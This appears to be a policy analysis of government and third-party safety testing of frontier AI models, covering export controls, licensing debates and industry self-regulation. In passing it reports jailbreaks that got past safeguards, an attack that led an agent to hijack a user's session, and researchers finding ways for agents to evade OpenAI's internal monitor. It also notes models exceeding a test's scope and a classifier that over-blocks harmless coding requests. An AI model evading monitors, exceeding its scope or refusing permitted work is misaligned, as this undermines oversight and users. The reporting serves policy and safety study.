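Companies have described several cases in which a government test led them to fix a flaw. In July 2025, a CAISI team found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have combined them with a method of tricking the AI to take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the attack worked about half the time and that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early but found these weaknesses in the version already on sale.

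UK AISI came closer to changing products before release. In May 2025 it began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, on both prototypes and finished systems, and met OpenAI's staff about once a week. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. By then the institute had sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the products, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its misuse detectors. Some of these fixes almost certainly came before a launch, though OpenAI doesn't date them individually.

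The deepest documented change was at Anthropic. Before release, both institutes tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. One attack got harmful exchanges past the classifiers in a way that a simple patch wouldn't have prevented. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic rebuilt the safeguards to address that whole class of attack. Anthropic reports vulnerabilities found both before and after deployment but doesn't say when this one was found.

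NIST and UK AISI publicized the companies' accounts. All four organizations benefit from a success story, but the accounts are detailed enough to be credible, and a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

Anthropic gave the testers design documents, the classifiers' live scores and unprotected versions of its models, so they found problems much faster than an outside attacker could. That speed is a good reason to give public evaluators deep access. But because the testers had that access, their success rate is weak evidence of the risk to ordinary users.

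The company had its own reasons to make all these repairs, since no company wants its customers to lose their accounts. The repairs also cost little compared with a postponed launch. No developer is known to have canceled a model or held it back for months because of a CAISI or UK AISI finding alone. The government probably contributed by finding flaws that others had missed. CAISI's attack combined ordinary hacking with manipulating an AI agent, and few teams are skilled at both. Testing also has dangers. In a UK AISI evaluation that began in July 2026, models from OpenAI and another company went beyond the test's scope in some cases.

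### The June order and two interrupted releases

Developers could ignore government test results before June 2026, and Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, did not formally change that. It directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and later to the public.

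The order applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates using classified tests of hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping with a biological weapon would therefore not be covered. The Congressional Research Service also points out that Trump provided no new money and that the reviews will not cover developers that decline to take part.

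Industry seems to have influenced the length of the review. Trump was about to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order gave the government up to 30 days.

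Then the government intervened in two releases.

| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs the order |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department puts both models under export controls, and Anthropic withdraws them |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request |
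| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| July 8 | Axios reports that OpenAI has approval for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |

The export controls barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the two models, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. The company had no reliable way to immediately check users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and said it contained no specific explanation (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

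The cause, by Anthropic's account, was a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including competitors' models, could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

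The government obtained commitments from Anthropic as well as a repair. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models", and to report malicious activity (The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access, staff to work beside them and significant computing power for their research.

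No research grant or contract clause is known to have changed a frontier developer's conduct so quickly. It is much less clear that the public became safer. If weaker models could do the same thing, as Anthropic claims, an attacker had alternatives throughout the 19 days. The claim serves Anthropic's interests, but the government hasn't published evidence against it. CAISI belongs to the same department that imposed the controls, and by Anthropic's account CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Either the testers' view did not decide the matter or the department had information it has not disclosed.

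Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests the motive was instead the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic over military use of Claude. The timing makes that plausible, but two weeks later officials also restricted a model from OpenAI, which had no such quarrel.

### Whether the voluntary framework amounts to licensing

Trump's order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, nonetheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had made the argument more fully in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

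Conner accepts that no single step created a license, and rests his case on their combined effect. Officials set the standard for a model, choose who gets it early and influence when the public can have it. A company that has watched a rival lose its best product overnight will treat a request as an order. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 when the government asked, but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government "picking the customers".

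People with different politics interpreted the events similarly. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, described the arrangement on June 26 as an involuntary licensing regime. Axios wrote of a "shadow AI policy" that officials make company by company.

The best argument against Conner's reading is legal. Just Security, a law and policy publication, explained that the administration couldn't impose a permit system without a statute, that the order invokes none, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 on schedule without breaking the order. The controls on Anthropic were mandatory, but they came from export law and applied to two models for 19 days.

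That argument shows the system would be vulnerable in court, but only if a developer sued. Anthropic, which did sue over the Pentagon's blacklisting, complied in June and negotiated. A company losing sales every day has a strong reason to settle before a judge can rule. So Conner's description of what developers faced in June and July is persuasive.

The period since August is harder to judge because the White House finished the framework and decided to keep it secret. If a developer released a covered model without offering the government access and faced no consequences, that would be good evidence that the framework is voluntary, but no such case is publicly known.

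In one respect the arrangement is worse than licensing, because an applicant for a license can usually read the requirements and appeal a refusal. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that the government publish the level of hacking ability or computing power that makes a model "covered" and keep the test questions secret. This would follow older export rules, under which the government for decades published the length of encryption key that triggered a review but kept its analysts' methods classified.

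Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases through a process set out in law by Congress. A review that applied to every developer would make faster rivals wait too, which research funding can't do. The June action instead removed one company's models while its competitors kept selling theirs.

### A possible industry regulator

The administration may let the companies run part of the system themselves. In early October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office help lead it (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). Its recommendations, due around the start of February, will reportedly cover how companies should report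 AI incidents (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*).

Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, as Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, a self-regulatory organization for American stockbrokers. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public must join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the SEC must approve most of its rules.

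An AI body of this kind could hire experts at salaries the government can't pay, charge its members for its costs, and change a test within weeks of a new model's release. Companies might also tell it about near misses that they would hide from the public. The White House accord already commits six companies to meet on common standards, so some of the groundwork exists. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust will require the government and others to work with the industry.

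An older case supports Nguyen's condition. American chemical makers adopted a safety and environmental program called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving more slowly than comparable companies outside it. At the time, the program had no outside audits and no real penalties, so a careless company could benefit from its reputation without improving.

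The inspection body that nuclear power companies set up in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, has a much better reputation. Its inspectors rate each plant, the industry's insurer takes the ratings into account, and a federal regulator can close a plant that ignores them. The utilities also knew that one more accident could ruin all of them. AI developers may come to feel the same way, though so far a scandal at one company has tended to send customers to another.

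The members of such a body can also shape its standards to favor themselves. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, learned that the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the antitrust laws applied to this conduct. Frontier developers could do something similar with less effort, for example by approving a test that costs $20 million to run, which they could afford but a start-up couldn't.

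Antitrust law could also apply to companies that cooperate for sincere safety reasons. Rivals can usually share a test method lawfully, but an agreement to hold back their next models for 60 days would be much riskier because it would limit what customers can buy. Safety is a weak defense for such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the engineering profession's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over their leaders' public support for a slowdown.

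Congress has reduced this risk for other industries. A 2004 law limits the damages that standards-writing organizations can face if they notify the antitrust authorities. The securities industry has broader protection, because courts have held that close SEC supervision can displace antitrust law. Public supervision of an AI body would therefore help with both problems, because an agency that approves the rules could reject the $20 million test and give members some legal protection. Guidance from Ferguson's FTC, which enforces antitrust law, wouldn't stop private lawsuits, and only Congress can grant a full exemption.

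### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have brought in outside evaluators without waiting for a regulator to require it. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, announced in October 2026, are six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

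In an earlier, three-week visit, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, tried to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it and learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models. It might have made that change anyway, but the change is closer to safety practice than most of the repairs that followed CAISI's tests, because it concerns how the company supervises its own systems.

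Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, which somewhat overstates the evaluators' independence. AI developers invited their evaluators and can stop inviting them. Banks pay the fees that fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of their main regulators, but they cannot choose their examiners, keep them out or edit their findings. Even bank examiners, who have legal powers, sometimes fail. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023.

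An evaluator's independence depends partly on who funds it. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for evaluations, although developers have given it free access to models and computing credits. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, has invested in Goodfire, a start-up that is one of OpenAI's assessors. There is no evidence that this has affected anybody's findings.

The best evidence on the effect of changing the source of funding comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013. Industrial plants there had to have their pollution audited, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report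 falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

Public money could pay for a similar pool in AI at modest cost. Thirty evaluators, six at each of five developers, would cost $15 million a year at $500,000 each, a little over half of the $27 million that the president requested for CAISI for fiscal 2027. But the auditors in Gujarat could enter the plants because the law required an audit. A federal grant to METR wouldn't give its staff a right of access to a developer that had decided to stop admitting them, so the money would have to come with a legal duty for developers to admit evaluators.

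Government funding would also make evaluators dependent on the government if officials could end grants at will. An evaluator might then hesitate to clear a company that the administration is fighting in court. Fees that all developers must pay, like those that will fund New York's new office, would reduce dependence on both the companies and the government if neither the companies nor the White House could pick the evaluators.
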